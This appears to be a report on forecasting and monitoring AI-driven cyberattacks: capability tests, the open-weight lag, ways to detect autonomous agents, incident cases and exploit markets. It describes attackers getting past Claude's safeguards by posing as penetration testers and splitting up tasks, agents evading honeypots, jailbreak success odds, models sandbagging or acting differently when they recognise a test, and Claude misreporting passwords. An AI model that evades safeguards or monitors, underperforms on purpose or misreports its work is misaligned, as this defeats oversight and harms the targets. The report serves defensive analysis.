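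Other features of the test might cause it to understate the models' capabilities. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did things it had not previously seen in its ranges, such as designing experiments and building their own tools. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve the range until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

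The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the post's conclusions, which are more measured than its title. The agency considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, particularly ones that don't meet its basic standards. It does not see the result as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation, and it expects defenders could detect such attacks. It advises organisations to take whatever they can off the internet, patch the rest within hours, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

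That last piece of advice also applies to forecasts, including the NCSC's own earlier one about fully automated attacks.

### The open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model, whose developer controls access to it, and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. It gives defenders some notice of what attackers will soon be able to run on their own computers with the safeguards removed.

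AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months. AISI gave several models the same tests and matched each open-weight model to an earlier closed model with similar results. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short problems as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. In tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

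That same month, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the results suggested a longer lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can develop a working exploit. NIST reports that Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome, control over what the target machine runs, in none of 41 samples, while the most capable models averaged 20. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models.

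The Decoder suggested that distillation, in which developers train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, might be the reason. If Moonshot had done this with Claude, Anthropic's safety filters would have blocked most answers about advanced attacks, so Kimi K3 would have had few to learn from. This would mean that safeguards on closed models also slow down open-weight ones, but it is still a guess about how Moonshot trained its model.

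In October Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with an Anthropic model from June. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the detailed results:

| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
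| Doing Life | starts inside; antivirus on every machine; planted route | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | starts outside, with one vulnerable website to attack; planted route | 1 of 10 | none |
| Zero Energy | no planted route | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The samples are so small that one model could be much better than the other. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Zero Energy adds little to the comparison because neither model solved it. AISI also didn't test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest, so the lag could be longer for that skill.

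Even so, a monitoring body that concluded in July that Moonshot was far behind would have needed to revise that conclusion within about four months. The lag was about four and a half months from June to the announcement in October, or about five months to November, when anyone could download the weights. The November date is better for this purpose because Moonshot could watch and block users until then.

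Each successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro also cost only around $42. Even if just one attempt in ten succeeded and failures cost the same, a break-in would cost about $420, and 100 break-ins about $42,000. Real targets would differ, but lack of money probably wouldn't stop a criminal group from reaching the threshold of 100 organisations.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Moonshot had said it reduced the model's offensive ability before release. Yet the model refused none of AISI's tasks and matched Mythos 5 on the cyber ranges. The reduction may have been small, or the original model may have been considerably stronger, and an outsider would need access to the original to find out.

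### When will today's best models have open-weight equivalents?

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Adding the lag to each release gives a date by which anyone may be able to download a model with similar skill:

| Closed model | 4-month lag | 5-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | January 2027 | February 2027 | April 2027 | July 2027 |
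| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | March 2027 | April 2027 | June 2027 | September 2027 |

The central estimate for when open-weight models will match the best model available at the end of 2026 is April 2027, with a range of March to June. The last column uses the longest lag AISI measured in 2025 and is a reasonable outer limit if progress is slower. An open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy might come as early as January, because GPT-6 Astra could already solve it. The NCSC expects open models to reach this level sometime in 2027, which fits every date in the table.

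The same method would have worked fairly well in spring 2026. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would have put an open-weight match between August and November. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, at the late end of that range, but it matched Mythos 5, which the research group Epoch AI describes as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview.

One success is limited support for the method, which also assumes that someone will choose to publish such a model. If the handful of companies that make that decision, or their governments, decide that a model that can take over a well-secured network is too dangerous to release openly, the lag could suddenly become much longer. But attackers don't always need to wait for open weights. The NCSC has seen them get access to commercial models through illegal resellers.

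### Between a score and an attack

In April 2026, capability scores made one of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. If such jumps reliably came shortly before waves of attacks, a wave should have followed within the next few months.

Attacks did not at first appear to keep pace with AI cyber capabilities. In June, Epoch AI noted the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview and that its release had brought no cyber catastrophe. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that this was still the official view. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in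 AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

These reports count slightly different things, and agencies need time to collect incidents. Together, they suggest a gap of about five months between the jump in scores and the rise in attacks. The PaperCut campaign, at the start of September, also fits this gap.

The September attacks may not have needed the new abilities, so it would be a mistake to treat the five months between the April scores and the attacks as the lead time. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The PaperCut agents also used flaws that the vendor had announced. Attackers may have needed until September to adopt agents that were already good enough, in which case the scores and the attacks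 were largely unrelated.

Scores also don't measure whether anyone wants to attack. A model would get the same score on a cyber range whether it was used by a company to find flaws and fix them or by a gang to find flaws and exploit them. Many users of the capable models are defenders, which is one reason for the record level of patching.

Another gap is that AISI tested the two Astra models with their safeguards off, and the public can't use those versions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. The real figure for a persistent attacker could be lower, because OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, or higher,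 because people learn from failed attempts. Attackers who use an open-weight model like Kimi K3.1 Pro don't face this obstacle.

The evidence on defended networks is mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model succeeded in all of its simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of evasion, it scored 52%, up from 51%. This small gain in evasion supports the NCSC's view that defenders could detect such an attack, but detection only helps if someone acts on it in time. Few IT departments respond within an hour, and the PaperCut agents got into 78 organisations in their first hour.

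Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's view that the Zero Energy results support a "Critical" rating, the top level on OpenAI's scale for cyber risk. OpenAI defines a model as "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion. The disagreement may be about what counts as hardened, since a network can follow many good practices and still have a way in that its designers missed. Many real networks are like that, so the AISI result seems more relevant to most organisations. Irregular's finding may be the better guide for a bank or a power company with a strong security team.

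### Exhausted tests and models that notice them

A test stops being useful as an indicator once new models get full marks, because a more capable model can't score any higher. For example, the best models reached ExploitBench's most serious outcome about half the time in July 2026, and by September OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The score may be lower because the new flaws are harder, or because the model saw discussions of the old ones, or even working exploits, during training. The rebuilt version is the better one to follow because it is closer to the position of an attacker who has just read a vendor's warning and has no exploit to copy. It will need new flaws regularly, and scores will be comparable only if each set is about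 equally hard.

AISI took five months to build a replacement test, Zero Energy, which is slightly longer than one doubling at the February rate. A test that is just too hard for today's models will therefore probably be solvable by the time it is ready. Designers have to aim at least one doubling further ahead, and more if they want the test to last.

Once models succeed every time, testers can still measure how quickly and cheaply they do it. GPT-6 Astra's median solution to Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Roughly two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 60% less on both measures. The price partly reflects what OpenAI charges. The hours are probably more informative for defenders, since that is how long someone would have to notice the attack.

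Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when told to. It reported no evidence of models doing so spontaneously, but it covered only models released up to October 2025, before the large jumps in capability in 2026. If a newer model did underperform deliberately, its score would be too low and a monitoring body would get less warning than it expected.

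Recognising a test could also make a model more willing to attack, as it may have done with the newer Claude models in Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident. Such a model might attack a cyber range at full strength but refuse to attack a real company. Its score would still fairly measure its ability, which is what matters if a criminal finds a way to direct it, but would be a poor guide to what it might do on its own during a legitimate job.

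### How far each result should move a forecast

Most signs come and go, but a capability stays once someone has it, especially if the model is free to download. A score therefore can't pick out a dangerous month. It can change how often a forecaster expects incidents from then on. By that standard, the results from 2026 rank roughly as follows:

| Rank | Result | Effect on a forecast |
|---|---|---|
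| 1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5, with public weights | raises the expected number of broad campaigns from November 2026 |
| 2 | Two models solve Zero Energy in every completed run | raises the chance of a severe incident, mostly from early 2027 |
| 3 | Evasion scores stay flat | lowers the chance of a long, undetected intrusion |
| 4 | Zero Energy becomes about 60% cheaper and faster to solve | a small increase for broad campaigns |
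| 5 | Time horizons double every 4.7 months, then faster | little for the coming year; a reason to use wide ranges beyond it |
| 6 | GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench | almost none |

Zero Energy is the more impressive achievement, and someone who worries mainly about a single severe attack could reasonably put it first. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks higher here because it is both capable and accessible. Attackers don't have to get past its safeguards, and no one can withdraw the model. Even so, its result justifies only a moderate adjustment. The PaperCut campaign happened before the model existed, which shows that broad campaigns didn't depend on it.

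The flat evasion score comes third because it is one of the few results that point towards less risk, and it concerns defended networks, which the ranges leave out. It is also one company's measurement of two models, and it would no longer be reassuring if another evaluator found that evasion was improving as fast as everything else.

Two future results would justify a larger change than any in the table. One is an open-weight model solving Zero Energy, which could happen as early as January 2027. The other is a model completing a range while a competent security team tries to stop it.

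## Finding autonomous attackers in network traffic and provider logs

Finding out what attackers are doing with agents requires monitoring real systems, because capability scores only show what agents could do. An agent that breaks into a company leaves traces on the machines it attacks and on the machines it runs from. If it uses a commercial model, the model's provider also has a record of its instructions and replies. Since 2025, investigators have found autonomous or nearly autonomous attackers through all three sources. These cases are good evidence that such attacks happen, but they are too few and too varied to show how fast the attacks are increasing.

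### What an agent's traffic looks like

A person attacking a server types a command, reads the reply and thinks before typing the next one. A script sends commands almost instantly but doesn't adapt. An agent can adapt as a person does, but at a speed closer to a script's. When a command fails, it can read the error message and send a corrected version within seconds, and many copies can do this at once against different machines.

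The security company Elastic lists the signs of autonomous agents that Hugging Face's responders noticed during the July 2026 intrusion. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds apart, because parallel copies had no information about each other's work or had lost the record of their own. They followed technically skilled steps with malformed or pointless commands, and they left encryption keys behind. They also worked from many short-lived sandboxes, so blocking any one machine would have achieved little.

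Speed alone was less distinctive. Elastic cites about 17,600 actions between roughly 9 and 13 July, an average of 150 to 180 an hour. A simple script can take more actions in a minute than the attacker averaged in an hour. A small human team might sustain the attacker's rate for an afternoon, but probably not day and night for most of a week while constantly changing approach.

Elastic recommends using these signs to sort alerts, but advises against blocking traffic based on them alone. It prefers alerts about outcomes, such as a data-processing program starting to collect passwords, and would keep them on even when the activity comes from an AI agent that a company has approved. Elastic sells such alerts, but its reasoning is sound, since a stolen password does the same harm whoever took it. However, these alerts don't record whether an agent caused the outcome, so a monitoring body would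 need someone to classify each incident afterwards.

Agents that write scripts are even harder to recognise. A sensor on a PaperCut victim's network, for instance, would often have recorded only a script, because the agents did much of their work in the attacker's workspace.

### Decoys that test for agents

Few people have an innocent reason to log in to a honeypot, so nearly every visitor is uninvited. To find AI agents, researchers can hide text in the honeypot's replies that a language model might act on, such as an instruction to run a particular command. A script will ignore the text, but a person might follow it, so researchers also time the response. A person would take longer, so a visitor that follows the instruction almost at once is probably an agent.

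Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran one of the first such decoys, a server that appeared to accept remote logins. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) reports that the server recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential AI agents in about three months, about one agent per million attempts.

All eight could be false alarms. A test that wrongly flags one attempt in a million would have flagged about eight ordinary ones. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is lower than that, researchers would have to run the test on about three million attempts known to come from people or scripts and get no false alarms. The trial does suggest that agents that fell for this test were very rare in 2024, but it can't show how many agents read the planted text and ignored it.

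AI models have since become more likely to ignore planted instructions, because developers train them to resist them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that don't rely on such instructions. Each offers something an attacker wants and requires the visitor to supply information to get it. One appears to hold access keys for a set of substations. The visitor must name the AI model it runs on during what looks like a routine connection step, and later write short texts of the kind a real service might require. If the name isn't credible, software compares the writing with samples from known models.

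The researchers rate each step by how differently models would respond to it, from 0 if all respond alike to 1 if their responses never overlap. Opening a web page reveals little about the visitor, while inventing an identity for a registration form reveals more.

Other steps identify the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. For example, some harnesses blank out passwords before the model sees them. If a visitor later tries to log in with the blanked-out version, that suggests it is using one of these harnesses.

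In experiments, the decoys identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time and the right harness out of four 92% of the time, compared with about 7% and 25% for guessing. Agents ordered to give a false name still wrote in ways that helped identify them. But the writing test always picks the closest model on its list, so it would mislabel an attacker using an unlisted model. The 90% figure also measures only how well the decoys distinguish one agent from another. Counting agents on the open internet requires knowing how often the decoys mistake people and scripts for agents.

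Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which a hacking agent identified 97% of freely available honeypots when its instructions listed the clues to look for, and 19% when they didn't. An attacker could therefore keep an agent out of honeypot counts by adding a few lines to its instructions.

### Who can see what

| Vantage point | What it can see | What it misses |
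|---|---|---|
| Internet sensors and honeypots | attempts against many networks, sometimes before any break-in | the agent's instructions; attackers who choose targets carefully |
| AI providers' account logs | instructions and replies, often from the planning stage | other providers' customers; models that attackers run themselves |
| Cloud and sandbox hosts | sudden computing use, connections to many unfamiliar machines | often, what the programs are for |
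| Victims | what the attacker did and took | other victims; usually, which model was behind it |
| Servers that attackers leave open | tools, target lists, stolen data | attackers who secure their servers |

Cloud hosts could notice a campaign early, because hundreds of agents need somewhere to run, but attackers can hide behind somebody else's account. In a campaign that Google described in September 2026, criminals first broke into an organisation's cloud systems and ran their agents there. As CyberInsider notes, the attacks then came from legitimate internet addresses, which may have made them harder to distinguish from normal traffic. The agents rotated addresses and fixed operational problems without constant human input, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Because the addresses kept changing, a host that waited for complaints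 about one of them would have acted too late.

Much of what is known about agents in 2026 comes from material that attackers carelessly exposed. The Cairn control panels were open to anyone who found them. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which Unit 42 identified the model and harness from logs the attacker had accidentally exposed. Google found another open server, running a system called Recon, that was managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. No monitoring body can count on such finds, and relying on them means the known cases come largely from careless attackers, who may be less capable than the rest.

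### The 2025 espionage campaign

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best example of a provider seeing an attack that its victims may have missed. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of decisions for each target. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (2025) calls the campaign GTG-1002 and puts the number of targets at more than 30.

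Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over about ten days it traced the operation, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. Some of them may already have known about strange activity on their own networks, but none could see the whole campaign. Anthropic could see the same accounts working through a list of targets, sometimes at several requests a second.

The logs were hard to interpret because the attackers told Claude that it worked for a security company carrying out a legitimate test, and they divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. Many of Anthropic's customers really do run such tests. Claude also sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so even the attackers couldn't rely on its reports without checking them.

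The lead time depends on who needed the warning. The first targets got none, because Anthropic detected the campaign only once it was under way. Later targets may have been spared entirely. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic first detected it. That is quick for an espionage case, but too late for other providers to look for the same attackers while they were active. Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work is hard to check, because nobody outside the company has the full logs.

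### The sightings of 2026

In September 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a data breach by an AI agent acting on its own. Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, reports that the agent scanned generic files for weaknesses, logged in to a company's systems, searched an application until it found a flaw, and used the flaw to change personal data and reach invoices. The AEPD's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, cautioned that the account came from the company's own notification and needed further analysis, and that one notification could not establish a statistical trend.

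Symantec's case, published on 21 October, came from a different kind of decoy, a fake AI service with no password that researchers set up for attackers to use. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Among the senders was an agent looking for a model to run on, which sent the decoy its full instructions. These described about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking into websites, stealing passwords and running networks of hijacked machines, and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

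That is unusually direct evidence of what the operators intended, but it doesn't show what they achieved, because the decoy ran none of the tools and the figure of 100,000 is a limit in the instructions, not a count of attacks. Symantec found nothing new in the individual techniques.

On 16 November, Google reported a system that its analysts named exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system compares the code of widely used software before and after each security update, works out which flaw the update fixes, then writes and launches an exploit. Google's analysts believe that it ran attacks from start to finish without a person involved. Data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Some AI-written exploits failed, and Google did not disclose how many organisations the system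 had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

The stolen data confirms that the operator had real victims, but it doesn't by itself show that the agents worked alone against each one. The server also held separate tools for exploring networks and guessing passwords, which a person could have run. Google is probably in a position to know more than it published.

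The same report mentioned two freely available tools, Cairn and PentAGI:

| Case | Published | Evidence of autonomy | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish company | September | the victim's account | 1 |
| Symantec's agent | October | the agent's full instructions | none |
| exploit_agent | November | Google's analysis of an open server | some, number undisclosed |
| Cairn, including a US aerospace target | November | the tool lets agents choose the steps | no count from Google |
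| PentAGI, organisations across Asia | November | automated scanning; the operator's role is unclear | none reported |

Unlike the PaperCut campaign, none of these cases is a clear example of a large incident. The table also looks more like a rising series than it is. It uses publication dates, so Symantec's agent appears after the Spanish announcement even though Symantec captured it earlier, in the summer. November has three rows because Google put three findings into one quarterly report. The Cairn activity that Google reported against an aerospace organisation might overlap with the campaign against chip and defence companies that Unit 42 described the same month, so the table may count one operation twice.

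Even an accurate count would be too small to show a trend. Suppose investigators confirmed three autonomous intrusions in one quarter and six in the next. If the true rate hadn't changed, six or more of the nine would still fall in the second quarter about 25% of the time. The second quarter would need around ten cases before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Other cases show why autonomy should be measured on a scale. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* groups seven incidents, including one in Taiwan in which the attackers took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. In a related campaign, a Chinese-speaking operator's agents did the scouting but stalled at login barriers. The operator then took over manually and stole data, according to Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*. A strict count of autonomous intrusions would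 exclude this campaign, although the victim might never have been attacked without the agents' scouting.

### One observer over a year

Comparing one organisation's reports over time removes some of the differences between investigators. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) has reported on attackers' use of AI fairly regularly. In November 2025, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains to malware that uses AI to change its behaviour as it runs. In February, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again led with productivity gains. By May, GTIG described "industrial-scale" use, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this.

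Google Threat Intelligence Group's September report described the credential thefts from the hijacked cloud account, which took under six hours. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to", according to ITPro. At that point the group had not seen agents exploit a zero-day against live targets entirely by themselves. In November it published its next report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

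This sequence is better evidence of a trend than the three sightings from different investigators, because the same group of analysts saw attackers hand more of the work to AI between one autumn and the next. It is less clear how much changed between September and November. Exploit_agent works from published updates, so it attacks flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. Google could therefore have described it accurately in November and still not have seen an autonomous zero-day attack, which was also missing in September.

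The reports also don't use a consistent measure. Google draws on break-ins that its Mandiant unit investigates, misuse of its Gemini model, and its own research, and it selects the cases that seem most notable. Firsts make a poor indicator because each can happen only once, so the next report has to feature a different one.

### What blurs the signal

Lawful agents produce much of the same traffic as criminal ones. Companies hire testers who use Cairn, AI laboratories run hacking tests that sometimes reach the open internet, and security researchers scan the whole internet to count vulnerable machines. An agent that attacks a honeypot does so without the honeypot owner's permission, but it may belong to a curious student or a badly configured test. The monitoring body could ask known testers and laboratories to declare the addresses they use, then exclude traffic from those addresses from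 its count. Criminals could copy the testers' behaviour but would find it harder to use their addresses, unless they broke into a tester's network.

Attackers can also slow their agents down. A random delay of a few minutes between commands defeats a test based on timing. The delay hardly matters to an attacker who is in no hurry, but it would seriously hinder one racing to exploit a new flaw before the victims install the update. Sensors are therefore more likely to catch broad, hasty campaigns like PaperCut than slow espionage.

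Providers can't see attacks run on private models, and the open-weight models that attackers can run themselves are only months behind the best closed ones. Exploit_agent used both leading commercial models and models its operator hosted locally, so a provider could have seen at most part of its activity. SecurityWeek reports that Google has seen a Chinese state-linked group experimenting with an automated attack pipeline. Such a group has good reason to keep its most sensitive work off American companies' servers, especially after Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign.

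When an attacker uses a stolen account, the provider logs the activity under the name of a paying customer. Google told Matthews and other reporters that victims in the most serious cases faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day and up to $1 million in total. The hacker who used Cairn against manufacturers and retailers spent about $5,000 on AI, so one day of theft on that scale would pay for about 20 such campaigns. Customers who check their bills monthly might not notice the theft for weeks.

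### Three series worth measuring

**Confirmed autonomous intrusions a month** is the closest of the three indicators to a large incident. A case should count only if an investigator has confirmed that the attacker got into a real system and has evidence that agents chose most of the steps. It should count toward the month of the break-in. Each entry should record the number of victims and how the case was discovered. Investigations take time, so counts for the latest months will always be too low, and the body should keep revising each month's figure for at least six months.

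This series can rise simply because more people report breaches. The Spanish authority received 287 breach notifications of all kinds in February 2026 and 786 in March (AEPD, 2026). Its 518 notifications in June included at least 185 that only amended earlier ones. If AI agents had caused a constant 1% of reported breaches, the count of agent-caused breaches would have almost tripled between February and March. The body should therefore publish both the total number of breaches its sources examined and the number they attributed to agents. The series is mainly a lagging indicator of individual campaigns, though a run of small intrusions could still precede a large one.

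**The share of honeypot sessions judged to come from agents** could give earlier notice, since attackers often try a tool on many machines before a campaign. Measuring it requires the same decoys in the same places every month. The share can mislead because most honeypot traffic comes from simple scripts. If a new worm doubles the total number of sessions, the share halves even if the number of agent sessions stays the same. Publishing that number alongside the share avoids this problem.

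Improvements in attackers' agents are harder to correct for. Each month, the body could run its own agents, built on current models, against the decoys and measure what share the test catches. If the test caught 80% in January and 40% in June, then 40 detections in each month would imply about 50 agents in January and 100 in June, while the uncorrected count would show no change. The correction would still miss attackers whose agents are more careful than the body's own, or who send only scripts to the target.

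**Stolen model access** should rise first, because attackers need a model before they can run agents. The large AI providers could each report how many accounts they confirmed as stolen each month, how much computing the thieves used, and how many of the accounts sent requests related to hacking. The last number matters because criminals also steal access to resell it, and their customers may only want a cheap chatbot. The dollar value of the stolen computing would be a bad measure on its own, since it also depends on providers' prices.

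Recorded thefts of model access could also fall because attackers can download models that are good enough, which gives them less reason to steal access to better ones. A fall in thefts would be reassuring only if the honeypots, which can detect an agent whatever model it runs on, also detected fewer agents.

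## Watching exploit prices, time to exploitation and attackers' talk

Attackers who use AI agents usually still need exploits. Some buy them, others build them from published patches, and many discuss both on forums that outsiders can read. Companies have tracked exploit prices, exploitation dates and forum conversations for years, so these records go back further than any count of AI agents. But most of the changes in these records in 2025 and 2026 have more than one explanation.

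### Who buys exploits, and which prices are public

A researcher who finds a new flaw can report it to the software's maker, which may pay a reward called a bug bounty and then fix the flaw. Brokers usually pay more because they keep the flaw secret and resell a working exploit, mostly to governments. Criminals trade with each other on forums and in private chats.

The best-known public prices are brokers' offers for exploits that take over a phone. Zerodium, a US broker, offered up to $500,000 for an iPhone exploit in its first public list in 2015, according to SecurityWeek. It tripled the offer a year later (Reisinger, 2016, *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*). Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, raised its maximum offer from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024 (SecurityWeek, *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*).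 The Russian broker Operation Zero raised its offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million in 2023, citing high demand, according to SecurityWeek.

Since then there has been less visible movement in prices. Zerodium appears to have closed in early 2025. Operation Zero offered up to $4 million for a Telegram exploit that March. The US government sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, after it acquired eight exploits from an executive at an American defence contractor. In May 2026 ForkLog found Crowdfense offering up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android exploits, the same as in its 2024 list. The clearest rise came from a defender, Apple, which doubled its top bounty to $2 million in October 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

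All of these figures are offers, and nobody outside the deals knows what buyers paid. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) therefore ranks brokers' lists below leaked invoices, government disclosures and press reports, and forum adverts lower still. In one such advert, recorded in Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026), a seller asked $17,000 for sole rights to a set of iPhone exploits. The exploits were probably fake or much weaker than described, because an honest seller could have approached a broker that offers millions.

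Phone exploits are also the wrong product to track for this purpose, so a monitoring body should largely ignore their prices and follow those for exploits against products that organisations connect to the internet. The PaperCut agents broke into servers, and an attacker who wants to reach 100 organisations needs a flaw in such a product. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces Crowdfense's offers for these exploits: $100,000 for one that runs commands on Cisco or Fortinet equipment, and $500,000 for one that does so on WordPress, the website software. At $100,000, an exploit that works against 100 organisations costs $1,000 per victim. TrendAI, which runs its own bounty programme, argues that exploits for firewalls and similar devices are cheap for the access they provide.

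### What a change in price would mean

The price of a firewall exploit could halve because AI had made flaws easier to find, giving sellers more to offer. It could also halve because defenders were patching faster, so each exploit stopped working sooner and buyers would pay less for it.

Faster patching can also push exploit prices up. If access to a target is worth $10,000 a day to a spy agency, the agency would pay up to $3 million for an exploit that lasts 300 days, but only $1 million for one that lasts 100. Suppose faster patching cuts an exploit's life from 300 days to 100. If exploits sell for $2 million, the agency stops buying and demand falls. If they sell for $500,000, it keeps buying, and demand rises because continuous access now takes almost four exploits a year instead of just over one.

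AI-assisted defenders can also find and fix flaws before sellers get to them, which leaves less to sell. The number of exploits sold is the second measurement that separates these cases:

| What changed | Price | Number sold |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes flaws cheaper for sellers to find | falls | rises |
| Defenders fix flaws before sellers find them | rises | falls |
| Exploits expire sooner, and buyers give up | falls | falls |
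| Exploits expire sooner, and buyers need replacements | rises | rises |

A falling exploit price with rising sales is the most worrying combination for an attack forecast. Something similar happened in May 2020, when Zerodium stopped buying certain iPhone exploits because researchers had submitted too many, according to *Zerodium Temporarily Stops Purchasing iOS Exploits Due to High Number of Submissions* (2020). Zerodium gave its reason, so observers didn't have to infer whether supply had grown or demand had shrunk.

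Brokers don't normally publish their sales, so the best available substitute is the number of zero-days that investigators find in real attacks. That number leaves out exploits that buyers keep in reserve or use without being caught. It has risen in 2026, while Crowdfense's offers for phone exploits have stayed the same. Supply and demand could both have grown, or Crowdfense may not have updated its page.

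Several of these changes may be happening at once. d'Antoine (2026), who works in the exploit trade, writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* that AI models now examine popular software so closely that a buyer can't assume a secret flaw will stay secret. She expects the market for such flaws to swing quickly between glut and shortage. If she is right, a monitoring body could learn very little from a single month's price and would need to see a change persist for several months.

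The cost of finding a flaw is easier to interpret than its price. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports a test of seven publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The flaw wasn't in the models' training data. They couldn't find it in May 2026, but finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September. Xint sells AI flaw-finding, and it used a single flaw that it already knew about. A real search also includes the cost of checking code that turns out to be sound.

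A flaw must also be turned into an exploit. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) treats a defect, a basic means of exploiting it, a chain of several exploits and the resulting access as separately priced products. Xint's $4 paid only for the defect, whereas Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a complete takeover through Chrome on a desktop computer.

If costs keep falling, attackers may stop buying exploits. An attacker whose agents write exploits from public patches, as Google believes exploit_agent's did, has no reason to buy from a broker. Sales and prices could then fall while attacks increased, and this would look like a loss of interest in exploits when read against the table above.

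### How soon attackers exploit a new flaw

Security companies' published figures for "time to exploitation" range from 80 days to minus seven. The figures differ mainly because the companies compare different dates and include different flaws.

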